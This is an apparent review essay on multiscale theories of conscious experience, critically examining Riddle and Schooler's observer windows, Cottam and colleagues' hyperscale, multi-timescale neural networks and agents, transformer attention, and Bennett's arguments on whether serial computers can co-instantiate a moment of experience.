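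### Why one observer, and why at the top

Riddle and Schooler leave open whether the lower windows are conscious. Consciousness might belong only to the top window, to every window above some threshold of complexity, or to every window at every scale. In the last case, they write, "You just happen to be the consciousness at the top of the hierarchy."

In the model, calling a lower window an observer means only that it integrates information. Riddle and Schooler illustrate this with a driver who thinks about consciousness on the motorway, turns her attention to the exits, and finds she has new theories when she parks. They infer that an observer window kept thinking while she watched the road. But the ideas are at least as likely to have formed quickly when she returned to the topic. Even if something did continue in the meantime, the example would show unnoticed processing, not an unnoticed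 conscious subject.

They include a single observer at the top because, they say, the model would otherwise resemble a nested version of Dennett's account of many partial versions. In their "opinion," people's unitary point of view requires such an observer. So the model assumes a single subject without explaining why there is one. In the earlier example of the phonetician and the secretary, this would be like adding a third person who hears from both. The meeting would then have one observer of every scale, but we would still need to know what makes the third person a single subject.

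They argue more fully for the observer's speed. The top window must be larger than a region of cortex, whose rhythms mostly run at 1 to 50 cycles a second, so it should be about ten times slower, at 0.1 to 1 cycle a second. Their best guess is one cycle every five seconds. A one-second cycle could combine eight speech sounds, spaced 125 milliseconds apart, into a short sentence, or five glances into a view of a landscape. They reject a 50-second cycle as too slow to match what people find when they introspect.

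If introspection helps to choose the level, the level's good fit with introspection isn't independent evidence for the model.

The slow cycle also creates a problem at its boundaries. Riddle and Schooler say that information arriving in different cycles of a window goes into different representations. If a cycle lasts five seconds, a sentence that begins in the fourth second would be split between two representations, which isn't how people hear it. They therefore make an exception for the top window, where they say a new cycle is probably a time when attention is more likely to shift, rather than a new moment. But then the length of the cycle no longer explains how people hear the sentence as a whole. A long sentence doesn't require a slow observer anyway, because, as Dennett and Kinsbourne argued, a brain state needn't last as long as what it represents.

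Slow activity also passes the synchrony test too easily. Suppose signals take 50 milliseconds to cross the brain. That delay is half a cycle of a rhythm of ten cycles a second, so activity at the two ends moves in opposite directions. In a five-second rhythm, the same delay is a hundredth of a cycle, and the ends correlate at 0.998. Almost any sufficiently slow process will therefore look like one window covering the whole brain. Breathing takes about four or five seconds per breath and leaves traces in brain recordings, so experimenters would have to rule that out as well.

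Finally, it's unclear why the top of the hierarchy is a person. Riddle and Schooler mention that observer windows may exist between individuals in social settings. If a choir formed a window larger and slower than any singer's, and only the largest and slowest window were conscious, the choir would be conscious instead of the singers. Their theory requires physical structures that maintain the synchrony, which may exclude choirs, but they don't state a rule for where the hierarchy stops. Integrated information theory has such a rule, called exclusion, but it implies that the lower levels aren't conscious at all.

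Unusual brains also leave the number of top windows uncertain. Riddle and Schooler think that a person whose main connection between the brain's two halves has been surgically cut may have two top windows, or one above more separate regions. For the twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, whose joined brains seem to share some perceptions, they suggest either two top windows that communicate or two that share some of the windows below. All four descriptions fit the model, so these cases can't yet be evidence for or against it.

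### Scale as a dimension

The Czech computer scientist Ivan Havel argued in 1995 for treating scale as a dimension, alongside space and time. A point in the middle of an oak lies within an atom, a cell, a trunk and a forest, and a scale coordinate specifies which of these you mean. If each step along this dimension is a factor of ten, a consonant and a ten-minute talk are about four steps apart. We could then describe an experience as covering four steps, just as a view covers forty degrees.

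Cottam, Ranson and Vounckx, in *The Metascalar Nature of Information*, adopt Havel's principle that every theory should include scale, and his view that what science calls objective is what a group of subjects agree on. For instance, the people von Baer imagined, who live for forty minutes, would all agree that grass never grows, and their science would call this objective.

Having positions on the scale dimension doesn't make one thing part of another, though. The refrigerator's hum and the sentence heard with it both have positions there, but neither is part of the other. To explain experienced nesting, Cottam and colleagues also need some account of how the levels connect.

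### Levels with gaps between them

In *Chaotic Computation for the Establishment of Unusual Hierarchies of Capability States*, Cottam and Vounckx (2019) describe an organism as atoms, then as molecules, as cells, as tissues and finally as itself. Each level is a model of the whole organism and has fewer elements than the one below. They distinguish this *model hierarchy* from the more familiar kind, in which atoms are parts of molecules and molecules are parts of cells.

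In the terms used here, their levels are coarse-grainings rather than nested parts. For example, descriptions of a talk as syllables and as sentences would be two levels of a model hierarchy, but a listener could have both descriptions without hearing a particular syllable as part of a particular sentence.

Information is lost between a lower level and a higher one. In Cottam and Vounckx's example, someone who sees only the answer 2 can't tell whether it came from 1 + 1 or 8/4. One can count such a loss in bits, as with the recordings of "cat" and "cap" earlier.

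*Living in Hyperscale*, by Cottam, Ranson and Vounckx, claims that real levels are much harder to connect than this. It describes each level as a region where simple rules work, separated from the next level by a complex region that no formal description can cross. The paper doesn't demonstrate this, and Simon's building is a counterexample to the general claim, because one can derive the slow changes in a room's temperature exactly from the fast exchanges between its cubicles. Levels involving cells and thoughts may be harder to connect than those in the building, but that needs to be shown case by case.

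### Hyperscale

If nobody can calculate one level from another, an organism that needs several levels at once has a problem. The proposed solution is *hyperscale*, a single representation that contains a simplified copy of every level. Cottam, Ranson and Vounckx, in *Scale, Hyperscale and Metascalar Information in Living Systems*, argue that simple representations of a complicated world help living things survive by letting them react faster. For example, a cook whose sauce is separating can think about the droplets of fat, the heat under the pan and the guests due at eight without working out how each level gives rise to the next.

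This would be a good description of a view across scales if the cook had all three in mind together. But *Living in Hyperscale* suggests that the "spotlight of consciousness" rests on a single location in hyperscale at a time, and it expresses wonder at how effortlessly people skip between scales. Hyperscale may therefore include every level while a person experiences only one at a time. That sounds like a listener switching from the lisp to the argument and back, rather than co-presence.

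The same paper attributes the unity of any system to quantum entanglement, a correlation between particles that separate descriptions of each particle can't reproduce. It attributes a digital computer's unity to the brains of its designers and users. The paper presents no measurement of entanglement between the levels of an organism. Entanglement also can't carry a message by itself, so it couldn't signal a change in one level to the rest of an organism.

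### Two views that observe each other

Cottam and colleagues divide each hierarchy into two halves: the levels, which represent the entity, and the complex regions between them, which represent its context, or ecosystem. Each half has its own hyperscale. In *The Metascalar Nature of Information* (2015), they claim that consciousness arises from "inter-viewing" between the two hyperscales, in which each observes the other. A further level, *metascale*, combines the two hyperscales into one.

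The idea has something in its favour, because an experience does seem to involve both a perceiver and surroundings. When you drive towards a wall, you see both that the wall is getting closer and that it is getting closer to you. But Cottam and colleagues still have to explain how a representation can observe anything. Two representations, such as a map of a café and a photograph of the street outside, don't become aware of each other just because they are placed face to face.

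Their answer depends on the biophysicist Koichiro Matsuno's idea that every measurement is a mutual observation. On that view, a cup and a table also observe each other. Cottam and colleagues accept that all things have some degree of awareness, so mutual observation can't distinguish a conscious organism from a cup. The difference would have to come from something about the complexity of the two hyperscales.

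According to *Hierarchy and the nature of information* (2016), hyperscales are approximations that form when someone observes a hierarchy from outside. This makes it harder to say who has the experience. If a hyperscale is how an organism looks from outside, the organism needs an observer within it that can take that outside view, and this observer seems to be the subject the theory was meant to explain.

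The account has also changed since 2015, when the two views were supposed to explain why there is any consciousness. In *Primal Awareness*, Cottam and Vounckx (2024) instead trace consciousness to a faint awareness that they suppose is the most basic property of the universe, with energy as science's incomplete description of it. In their account, the levels of the brain amplify this awareness into consciousness, and mutual observation between the hyperscales only "possibly" produces *self*-awareness.

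In the newer version, Cottam and Vounckx make the testable claim that consciousness should increase with the amount of information processing, and so, very roughly, with the size of the brain. That would put elephants well above humans. Using the number of neurons instead doesn't work better, because most of the human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and people born without a cerebellum are still conscious.

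### What stays the same drops out

Cottam and colleagues added in 2015 that consciousness contains only rapidly changing things. Whatever stays the same drops out through habituation and what they call *stasis neglect*. They had already used the term in the title of a 2011 paper, *Anticipative stasis neglect as a creator of consciousness*.

People often notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops, and a faint patch at the edge of vision can vanish within seconds if you keep your eyes still. This makes sense for a brain, because a signal that never changes carries no new information.

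This threatens the multiscale view because the largest things in an experience usually change the least. The subject of a conversation may stay the same for ten minutes and the room for the whole evening. If only rapid change gets into consciousness, a listener should be conscious of the consonants but not of the argument, yet people's reports suggest nearly the reverse. One could reply that the argument keeps developing even though its subject stays the same. Whether that reply works depends on how fast a change must be to count as rapid, which Cottam and colleagues don't specify.

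They also have to explain why people don't notice the awareness they attribute to lower levels. *A Biosemiotic View on Consciousness Derived from System Hierarchy* (2013) compares the situation to radio, where a steady carrier wave transports a changing signal. The lower awarenesses may be present but outside the centre of attention, and recognisable at most as "neural noise". This doesn't easily explain how people experience fast things as parts of slow ones, as when a listener hears a consonant as part of a word and not as noise behind it.

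The same chapter cites the two halves of the brain as support for two hyperscales, describing the left side as logical and the right as intuitive. This popular contrast exaggerates real differences, such as the left side's greater role in language for most people. Even if it were accurate, the distinction between logic and intuition is not the same as the one between an entity and its context.

### Why formal computation is supposed to fail

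Cottam and Vounckx argued in 2019 that a conventional digital computer can't build a hierarchy of this kind. One reason is its clock, the signal that makes all the gates (the switches that carry out logical operations) change state in step. The clock isolates the gates from one another between steps, so the machine as a whole can affect them only in ways its designer or programmer arranged. In an organism, by contrast, a change at one level should make all the others adjust.

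Their other reason is physical. Gates can't be smaller than atoms, and signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 10 centimetres during one cycle of a three-gigahertz clock. As a computer gets larger, it spends more of its time waiting for signals, and its capability levels off. Cottam and Vounckx claim that this limit lies below the first higher level of a natural hierarchy, even with atom-sized gates.

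The curves that illustrate the claim have no units, so they don't show how high the ceiling or the next level is. The physical comparison also seems to favour computers. If size and speed set the limit, brains should reach it before computers, because nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, roughly three million times slower than light, and a neuron's body is hundreds of times wider than a modern transistor.

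Cottam and Vounckx reply that living systems escape through *chaotic computation*, which uses systems so sensitive to small differences that they can explore many possibilities quickly. They think it allows much denser processing than logic gates do, and that reaching one higher level would make the next easier to reach. They call this step speculative, admit that it is hard to imagine how to start a useful chaotic computation, and don't describe a machine that would do it. Their conclusion applies only to ordinary digital computers, because they think a chaotic machine might have intelligence and consciousness.

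### Which terms anyone can measure

| Term | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|
| Synchrony, coherence and cross-frequency coupling (Riddle and Schooler) | Yes, with formulas, though without a cut-off between one window and two |
| Observer window | Partly, by a peak in the brain's rhythms together with synchrony |
| Top window | Partly, because there is a range of frequencies to look for but no agreed signature |
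| Whether a window is conscious | No |
| Scale (Havel) | Yes, as size or duration |
| Information lost between levels (Cottam and colleagues) | Yes, once someone specifies the levels, which the authors don't do for a brain |
| Gate size and signal speed | Yes |
| Stasis neglect | Partly, by how long people take to stop noticing something constant |
| Complex region, hyperscale and metascale | No |
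| Mutual observation between hyperscales | No |
| Primal awareness | No |

*Living in Hyperscale* does contain one countable quantity, the number of indirect links. In a chain of five elements, four pairs are neighbours and six pairs connect only through other elements. A chain with a million direct links has about 500 billion indirect ones. The paper suggests that the indirect links in large networks explain why mind seems so different from body. But a row of a million dominoes has just as many indirect links, and a network in which every element connects directly to every other has none.

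Riddle and Schooler's theory is therefore easier to test, since researchers can at least record the rhythms and check whether they behave as predicted. The entries that matter most for consciousness are still "no" for both theories.

### Where the viewpoint is, and what reaches it

Riddle and Schooler place the viewpoint at a particular level of the hierarchy and give it a speed. They suggest that it is located in the outermost layer of the cortex, which has few cell bodies but far-reaching connections. This differs from Northoff's view that slow activity sets the conditions for consciousness, while faster cortical activity corresponds to it most closely. Cottam and colleagues assign the viewpoint to a representation of all the levels, or to the relation between two such representations, rather than to any single level.

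Riddle and Schooler say that the top window contains the richness of processing in billions of neurons, but also that people get by with "a reduced set of icons". Their examples mostly support the second claim. A pianist decides to play a phrase without knowing which muscles will move, and someone who knows that a pattern is an optical illusion can't stop seeing it. Icons are also easier to reconcile with the slow cycle, because a window that changes every few seconds could hold a fast event as a fixed pattern, much as a page of music shows quick notes without moving. You would then experience one click as coming before another, without anything in the top window having to happen in 40 milliseconds.

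Hyperscale also contains simplified copies, but it has them for every level, so there is no lowest level at which detail stops. In Riddle and Schooler's theory, access weakens with each step down until proteins are out of reach. If Cottam and colleagues were right that hyperscale includes every level, we would expect people to have some awareness of their own molecules, but nobody learned about molecules by introspection. If such awareness is called neural noise, the two theories differ little in practice.

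The two theories differ more clearly on slow things. Bagpipes play a tune over a drone, a low note that doesn't change. If stasis neglect is right, a listener should stop hearing the drone after a while but still hear the tune. If there is a slow window at the top, it should be able to take in a sound that lasts for minutes, so the listener should keep hearing the drone. Most people would probably say they do keep hearing it, though perhaps only because it is there whenever they listen for it. The drone also keeps affecting how the tune sounds, since the same note can be sweet over one drone and harsh over another.

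## Networks and robots built with several timescales

The designer of an artificial network can set the timescale of every unit, record the activity of all the units and remove parts, whereas nobody can slow down one region of a person's brain and leave the rest unchanged. Building such networks can therefore show whether a difference in timescale is enough to make fast activity work as part of slow activity.

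### A robot with fast and slow units

Yamashita and Tani (2008), in *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, taught a small humanoid robot to handle a block. They used a single network of 180 units and made some units slower than others. Earlier models typically had a separate module for each basic movement and a higher module that switched between them, but similar movements competed for the same module.

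Their network is *recurrent*, which means that its activity at one step feeds into the next. Each unit has an internal state *u*, which follows the rule

u_next = (1 − 1/τ) · u + (1/τ) · (weighted input)

The weighted input is the sum of the signals from other units, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. The time constant τ determines how much of its old state a unit keeps at each step. A unit with τ = 5 keeps 80%, so after 50 steps it has 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.001%, left. A unit with τ = 70 keeps 69/70 at each step and still has about 49% after 50 steps. Each step lasted 150 milliseconds in the robot, so 50 steps took 7.5 seconds.

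As in the brain, this decay doesn't limit what the whole network can remember, because fast units can also keep a signal going by passing it among themselves.

Sixty units had a τ of 5 and twenty had a τ of 70. The other hundred handled the robot's joint angles and the position of the block. An experimenter guided the robot's hands through five tasks. In three of them, the robot moved the block three times, either up and down, left and right, or backward and forward. In the other two, it touched the block with one hand or clapped three times. For every task except clapping, the block started in five different places. The network learned to predict the next joint angles and the next position of the block, and the robot then moved its joints to the predicted angles. Over five training runs with different initial connections, it succeeded 99% of the time on average.

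As the robot moved the block up and down, the activity of the fast units repeated with each lift, while that of the slow units changed gradually without repeating. The fast pattern for a given movement also shifted with the block's position, but the slow pattern stayed almost the same. Yamashita and Tani concluded that the fast units had come to represent *primitives*, short reusable movements such as reaching or lifting, and that the slow units represented the order of the primitives.

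They tested this by teaching the robot two new sequences, such as up-and-down followed by left-and-right, while changing only the connections between the slow units and the fast ones. The robot performed both perfectly, and the fast units' patterns for each movement stayed much the same. A movement could therefore be reused in a new sequence, as a syllable can be used in several words.

The robot began every task in the same posture, with its fast units in the same neutral state. Only the starting state of its slow units differed, so that state determined which movements followed. This is direct evidence of a slow state governing fast ones, as in Kiebel, Daunizeau and Friston's model. The same experiment would be very hard to do in a brain.

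However, Yamashita and Tani chose the starting states themselves and used the same one for a given task wherever the block was. They acknowledge that this may have helped the slow units develop a pattern that didn't depend on the block's position. The slow units also had no direct connection to the senses, which may have helped separate the two roles.

To test whether the timescales mattered, Yamashita and Tani kept τ at 5 in the fast units and lowered it in the slow ones. When the two values were equal, the network learned the original tasks significantly worse, and the difference was much larger for the new sequences. It did much better once the slow units were more than about five times slower than the fast ones. They suggest this is because a whole task lasts about five times as long as one primitive. If so, the network needs roughly the same range of timescales as its tasks.

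Equalising the timescales in this way made all the context units fast, so it removed the long memory as well as the difference in speed. A version with a τ of 70 throughout would help show whether the network needs both speeds or only some slow units. Also, because the comparison measured performance errors, it doesn't directly show that primitives and sequences got mixed up when the timescales were equal.

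### A fast network inside a slow one

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, also took the idea of two timescales from the brain, but used it to solve puzzles. Their model has a fast network and a slow one with identical designs. The slow network is slow only because it stays frozen most of the time:

fast_next = F(fast, slow, puzzle), at every step

slow_next = S(slow, fast), at every T-th step

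The fast network is supposed to settle into a stable state while the slow one is frozen. The slow network then updates, which gives the fast one a new starting point for another round.

The model has 27 million *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, far fewer than a typical language model. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring rules from a few pairs of coloured grids. Much larger language models of the time scored lower, with o3-mini-high at 34.5% and Claude 3.7 at 21.2%.

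Wang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance to the brain. They measured how many independent directions each network's activity varied in, using the *participation ratio*:

(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is the variance in one direction. The ratio is 4 if the activity varies equally in four directions, and about 1.06 if one direction has 97% of the variance and three others have 1% each. After training on Sudoku, the slow network had a ratio of about 90 and the fast one about 30. In an untrained copy, both networks had ratios just over 40, so the difference came from training. In mouse cortex, the corresponding ratio also rises from sensory to higher areas, by a factor of about 2.25, compared with 3 in the model.

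This shows that the two networks learned different roles, but not that one represents parts of what the other represents. A network can have many different states without any of them being a whole made of the other network's parts. Wang and colleagues call the evidence correlational.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, then investigated whether the hierarchy explained the score. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 32% on hidden puzzles of the same kind and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the researchers replaced the two networks with one ordinary network of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure, the score came within about 5 percentage points of the original. The original used more computation, which may explain part of that gap.

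An outer loop, in which the model refines its own draft answer, mattered much more. A single refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. ARC Prize also found that the model scored 31% when trained only on examples from the tasks it would face, compared with 41% when trained on the full set. So most of its success came from learning those particular tasks. It can't attempt a puzzle whose label it didn't see during training.

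A later paper, *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), also notes that the gains may come largely from recurrence, the repeated use of the same network, rather than from hierarchy. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with about 7 million parameters, reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that the original model violates the assumption that it settles into stable states as intended. It has several stable states, some of which correspond to wrong answers, and it tends to stay in the first one it reaches. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), Ge, Liao and Poggio test alternative versions and consider this kind of model promising but still at an early stage.

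A more basic limitation for the multiscale view is that the puzzle is a still picture, so nothing in it is fast or slow. Only the process has two timescales, much as brain circuits have different timescales even when a person is listening to a steady tone. A better test would use input with short events inside long ones, as the robot's tasks did.

### How a transformer uses the past

Most large language models are *transformers*. The robot's units had to carry the past forward in their own states, but a transformer keeps a stored entry for every word so far and looks up what it needs. (Strictly, the entries are for *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.)

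Each entry has a *key*, which the model uses to find it, and a *value*, which holds its content. For the current word, the model calculates a *query* and compares it with every key. Each comparison gives a score *s*, and the weight of entry *i* is

w_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

The result of the look-up is the average of all the values, weighted by *w*. If three entries have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The formula does not lower a word's weight as the word gets older, so a name from 5,000 words ago can get the largest weight if it is still within the *context window*, the longest text the model can use at once.

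Engineers call this calculation attention. It resembles selective attention in one respect, because the weights add up to 100% and one entry can gain only if others lose. But the look-up keeps every entry, so one with almost no weight in one look-up can get nearly all the weight in another. A person who misses the gorilla while counting passes, by contrast, has no stored copy of the film to search afterwards. A model with 32 layers and 32 look-ups per layer calculates 1,024 sets of weights for each word, and no single set determines what the model as a whole attends to.

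These differences also make it hard to apply Watzl's ordering from centre to periphery. The model has many orderings at once, which may conflict, and most of them do not last until the next word.

A transformer meets one condition for co-presence, because information about the latest word and the first page is available at the same step. It may do this better than a human listener, who soon forgets the exact wording. But a hard disk also keeps the wording, so it matters more whether the model organises the text into units of different lengths.

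David Skrill and Sam Norman-Haignere (2023) swapped words in a text and measured how much a language model's later activity changed. In the model's early layers, a word's influence depended mainly on how many words ago it occurred. In later layers, it depended more on structure, such as whether a sentence had ended in between. An untrained model didn't show this pattern. The brain's temporal receptive windows seem to change in a similar way between auditory cortex and the language regions.

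The similarity has limits. Refael Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict the brain activity of 219 people who listened to stories. The predictions were good only when the models used a few dozen words of context or fewer. For brain regions with long windows, the predictions improved when a model combined the recent words with a running summary of everything before them. Those regions therefore probably work with something more like a summary than a transcript, although a model can predict brain activity without working as the brain does. If so, the listener who hears "shelf" at the end of the sentence has kept only a coarse-grained representation of the cat, whereas a transformer can still look up the word itself.

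### Memories that change at different rates

A transformer's look-ups respond to every new word, but the parameters that hold its general knowledge stay fixed after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a brain injury that prevents a person from forming new long-term memories. Its statement that current models "only experience the immediate present" is an analogy, not a finding about experience.

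The Google team's remedy is a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. A block with a chunk size of *C* updates its parameters once every *C* tokens, using the errors accumulated since its last update. With chunk sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000, the blocks would update 300, 30 and 3 times over a text of 3,000 tokens. A slower block may still hold useful information that a faster one has overwritten.

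In one test, a model learned two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in its context and translated phrases into English. An ordinary version that learned them one after the other lost most of what it had gained. A version with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary version did when it learned each language separately. More levels also helped in tests of finding information in long documents.

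Behrouz and colleagues' full design, Hope, includes several other new components, so they removed components one at a time. Without the chain of memory blocks, *perplexity* rose from 12.24 to 13.04. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Average accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 58.1% to 57.3%. Five of the six other changes raised perplexity by more. These are the designers' own tests, and they suggest that memory that updates at several rates helps modestly in general language tasks and more when a model has to keep learning.

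The word "nested" refers here to learning. In one version, each slower level learns the starting point from which the next faster level adapts. A slow state again governs a fast one, but this differs from the way a sentence contains words. The chunks have fixed lengths, so a block that updates every 512 tokens may update mid-clause. Its chunk contains the shorter chunks of faster blocks in any text, even a list of random words. To show that the levels represent parts and wholes, researchers would have to find activity that changes at the ends of sentences or episodes, wherever they occur.

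### An agent that monitors its own timescales

Ying Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, built an agent that comes closer, at least in its design, to a view across scales. It lives in a simulated ring-shaped world with five food sources and two predators. Its network has three levels with time constants that start at 5, 30 and 100. Every ten steps, a shared workspace modelled on global workspace theory collects recent states from all three levels and sends information back to them.

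Three additional modules monitor the network. One estimates the agent's confidence and how surprising its latest state is. Another predicts the agent's own states five steps ahead. The third produces a "felt duration", which affects how much weight the agent gives to future rewards.

Xie scored each agent by the amount of food it ate per death and averaged the results over 20 runs:

| Version | Food per death after 10,000 steps |
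|---|---|
| All three modules | 0.75 |
| No modules | 0.74 |
| No modules, but a larger network | 0.86 |
| Modules trained on random targets | 0.85 |
| A time constant of 30 at every level | 0.87 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so neither the self-monitoring nor the range of timescales gave a measurable advantage. The evidence against a benefit from the range of timescales is weak, though, because Xie tested the single time constant only in the simplest world and with short training. The scores also varied widely from run to run.

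The modules failed because their outputs hardly changed. In one run that Xie examined closely, the agent's confidence stayed near 0.47 even when a predator caught it. Felt duration changed the weight on future rewards by less than 0.03%. The gates on the workspace's messages were also nearly shut, so the three levels can't have exchanged much through the workspace.

Xie then rewired the agent so that its decisions depended on the modules. Low confidence made it explore more, surprise triggered the workspace, and predictions of its own states fed into its choice of action. In a harder world, where some food was poisonous and the predators' speed varied, the score rose from 0.90 to 1.08 after longer training (p = 0.06). But an agent without modules scored 1.03, and a larger network without them scored 1.18. The rewiring may have raised the score only by undoing some harm from the original modules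 or by giving the network more capacity.

The self-monitoring modules did learn that the slow level is easier to predict than the fast one. As Xie points out, this follows from the design, because the slow level changes less at each step. Xie doesn't claim that the agent has phenomenal consciousness. The results are a good reason not to infer it from the names of the parts, since a module for "felt duration" can run for thousands of steps without affecting anything the agent does.

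### Why performance can't reveal a subject

Two parts of the multiscale claim have counterparts in these systems, though only as facts about what the systems represent:

| System | Are several scales available at once? | Does it represent short items as parts of long ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita and Tani's robot | Yes, in its fast and slow units | Yes, movements within sequences |
| Wang and colleagues' puzzle solver | Only in the process, because the puzzle stands still | Not shown |
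| Transformer language models | Yes, in the stored context | Partly, because later layers follow the structure of the text |
| Behrouz and colleagues' Hope | Yes, in blocks that change at different rates | Not shown |
| Xie's agent | Yes, though the workspace hardly connects them | Not shown |

The remaining part, a single subject, is missing from the table because none of the experiments tests for it. They measure success at tasks, which doesn't depend on whether the system is one perceiver. Suppose the puzzle solver's fast and slow networks ran on two computers in different buildings and sent each other their states after every step, just as the phonetician and the secretary could pass notes without becoming one listener. The answers and the score would be the same.

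It's also unclear where such a subject would begin and end. The robot's slow units held its goal, but the experimenters had put that goal there by setting the units' starting state. To explain what the robot does, one can draw the boundary around the slow units, the whole network, or the network and its body, and the update rule is the same in each case.

Unlike the other systems, language models can answer questions. After reading a story, a model may correctly identify a misspelt word, the sentence it was in and the point of the plot. Such answers are evidence of access at all three scales, as they would be in a person, but inferring experience from access is harder to justify for a model. Whether running the right computation would be enough for experience is a separate question, and we can't settle it by asking the model what reading is like. The model learned from text by people who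 have such experiences and often describe them, so it could produce the same description without experiencing anything.

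## Whether a digital computer could hold one moment of experience together

*Computational functionalism* is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. If it's true, a computer running the right program could in principle have an experience that spans several scales. Critics reply that it also matters how the machine runs the program. One objection is that a simple processor does one thing after another, so the parts of an experience might never exist in it at the same time.

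### In turn or together

Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, puts this objection into mathematical form. He treats a moment of experience as a set of ingredients, each a physical condition that is either true or false of the system at a given time. Suppose that seeing a red ball has two ingredients, red and round, and that a machine has a unit for each but can run only one at a time:

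| Step | Colour unit | Shape unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | idle |
| 2 | idle | active |

Within a window of two steps, each ingredient occurs, but they never hold together. The two conditions differ only in the order of "every" and "some":

- *Occurrence*: for every ingredient, there is some time in the window at which it holds.
- *Co-instantiation*: there is some time in the window at which every ingredient holds.

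Similarly, every employee may have come to the office on some day this week without there being a day when everyone was in.

Co-instantiation guarantees occurrence, but Bennett proves that occurrence is possible without co-instantiation when a window has at least two steps and an experience has at least two ingredients. In his proof, a system has three states, *a*, *b* and *c*. One ingredient is present in *a* and *c*, and the other is present in *b* and *c*. A system that goes directly from *a* to *b* has had both ingredients, but never together, because it skipped *c*. Bennett calls these facts elementary.

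He then defines a machine's *concurrency capacity* as the largest number of contributors that can be active in the same step. If an experience needs *n* contributors active at once and the capacity is lower than *n*, the machine never co-instantiates it, however long the window. For example, a machine that can run 64 contributors at a time needs 16 steps to run 1,000, and no step has more than 64 active. A faster clock shortens the time those steps take but doesn't raise the limit of 64.

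Bennett connects this argument to consciousness through a postulate called *StrongSync*, which says that if a moment is experienced, all its ingredients are present together at some instant within its window. The alternative, *WeakSync*, requires only that each ingredient occurs at some point in the window. A strictly sequential machine can't have any experience that needs two or more simultaneous contributors if StrongSync is true, but it remains a candidate under WeakSync.

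StrongSync would set a physical requirement for co-presence. It wouldn't explain why we experience some things as nested within others, because a refrigerator's hum and a sentence can also be present at the same instant without either being nested in the other.

### Evidence for simultaneity

Bennett supports StrongSync with findings from brain research. When one image nearly hides another, brief gamma-range synchrony between distant brain areas accompanies people's reports of seeing the hidden image, even where local activity is similar whether or not they see it. In non-REM sleep, the brain's response to a magnetic pulse can be strong but stays local. The complexity of the brain's response to such pulses also tracks the level of consciousness, as described earlier. He says these findings don't prove StrongSync, and he adopts it as a working hypothesis.

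Synchronised rhythms and responses to magnetic pulses are better evidence that brain areas communicate than that they are active at the same instant. Researchers usually measure synchrony as a steady relation between two rhythms, which allows a constant delay. Two areas with a rhythm of 40 cycles a second could peak 6 milliseconds apart on every cycle and still count as synchronised. The response to a magnetic pulse also takes time to spread. A supporter of WeakSync can agree that the parts of a conscious brain have to communicate but deny that they have to be active at the same instant.

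The speech recordings discussed at the start come closer to what Bennett needs, because brain activity at any instant carried traces of at least three successive speech sounds. The brain evidently holds neighbouring sounds together, but the recordings don't show whether it must do so for anyone to hear a word.

### Stored results and parallel chips

Bennett also proves that the two conditions are equivalent if every ingredient, once true, stays true until the window ends. Computer memory works this way. If the colour unit stores its result at step 1 and the shape unit stores its result at step 2, the memory then contains both, so even a serial machine can co-instantiate "red is stored" and "round is stored".

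The result about capacity avoids this only because Bennett defines an ingredient there as a contributor being *active*. This choice needs a defence, because when he discusses brains in a later paper, he counts cell voltages and the temporary states of synapses as ingredients, along with the firing of neurons. A synapse's state is more like a stored result than an operation in progress. Unless there is a reason to count a synapse's state but not a memory cell's, the result doesn't exclude serial computers.

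Whether a language model could hold one moment of experience together also depends on whether stored data counts as present. A transformer keeps data about earlier words while it computes the next one. If that data counts, the first page and the latest word are present in it at the same time. If only active operations count, most of the text is absent at any given step.

Real computers aren't strictly serial, as Bennett acknowledges. An AI chip performs many thousands of multiplications in one clock cycle, and even a processor running a single program switches many transistors at once. The practical question is therefore which physical scale of parallel activity matters. A machine with enough capacity can satisfy StrongSync, but Bennett doesn't say how many simultaneous contributors any human experience needs, so his theorem can't yet exclude a particular chip.

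### How big a moment can be

Two neurons in different people's heads might happen to be in the right states at the same instant, but nobody would call that one experience. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Bennett (2026) therefore also requires that the places carrying the ingredients exchange signals in both directions within the window. He calls the combined requirement *Chord* and the looser alternative *Arpeggio*, after notes played together and notes played in turn.

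Since signals take time to travel, Chord limits the size of a conscious system:

D ≤ κvθ

D is the largest distance between any two of the places, v is the highest signal speed and θ is the length of the window. The factor κ depends on which places must exchange signals directly. A round trip between two directly linked places must fit into θ, so one direction takes at most θ/2 and the link is at most vθ/2 long. If the most distant places are h links apart, D is at most h × vθ/2, so κ is h/2. With a central hub, every place is at most two links from every other and κ is 1. If every place must reach every other directly, κ is ½.

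For signals between the two halves of the brain, Bennett uses a speed of 10 metres a second, well below that of the fastest nerves. The largest permitted size is then:

| Window | Through a hub | All directly connected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 0.2 metres | 0.1 metres |
| 50 milliseconds | 0.5 metres | 0.25 metres |

He takes a human brain to be about 0.15 metres across, so it fits in every case except a 20-millisecond window with direct connections.

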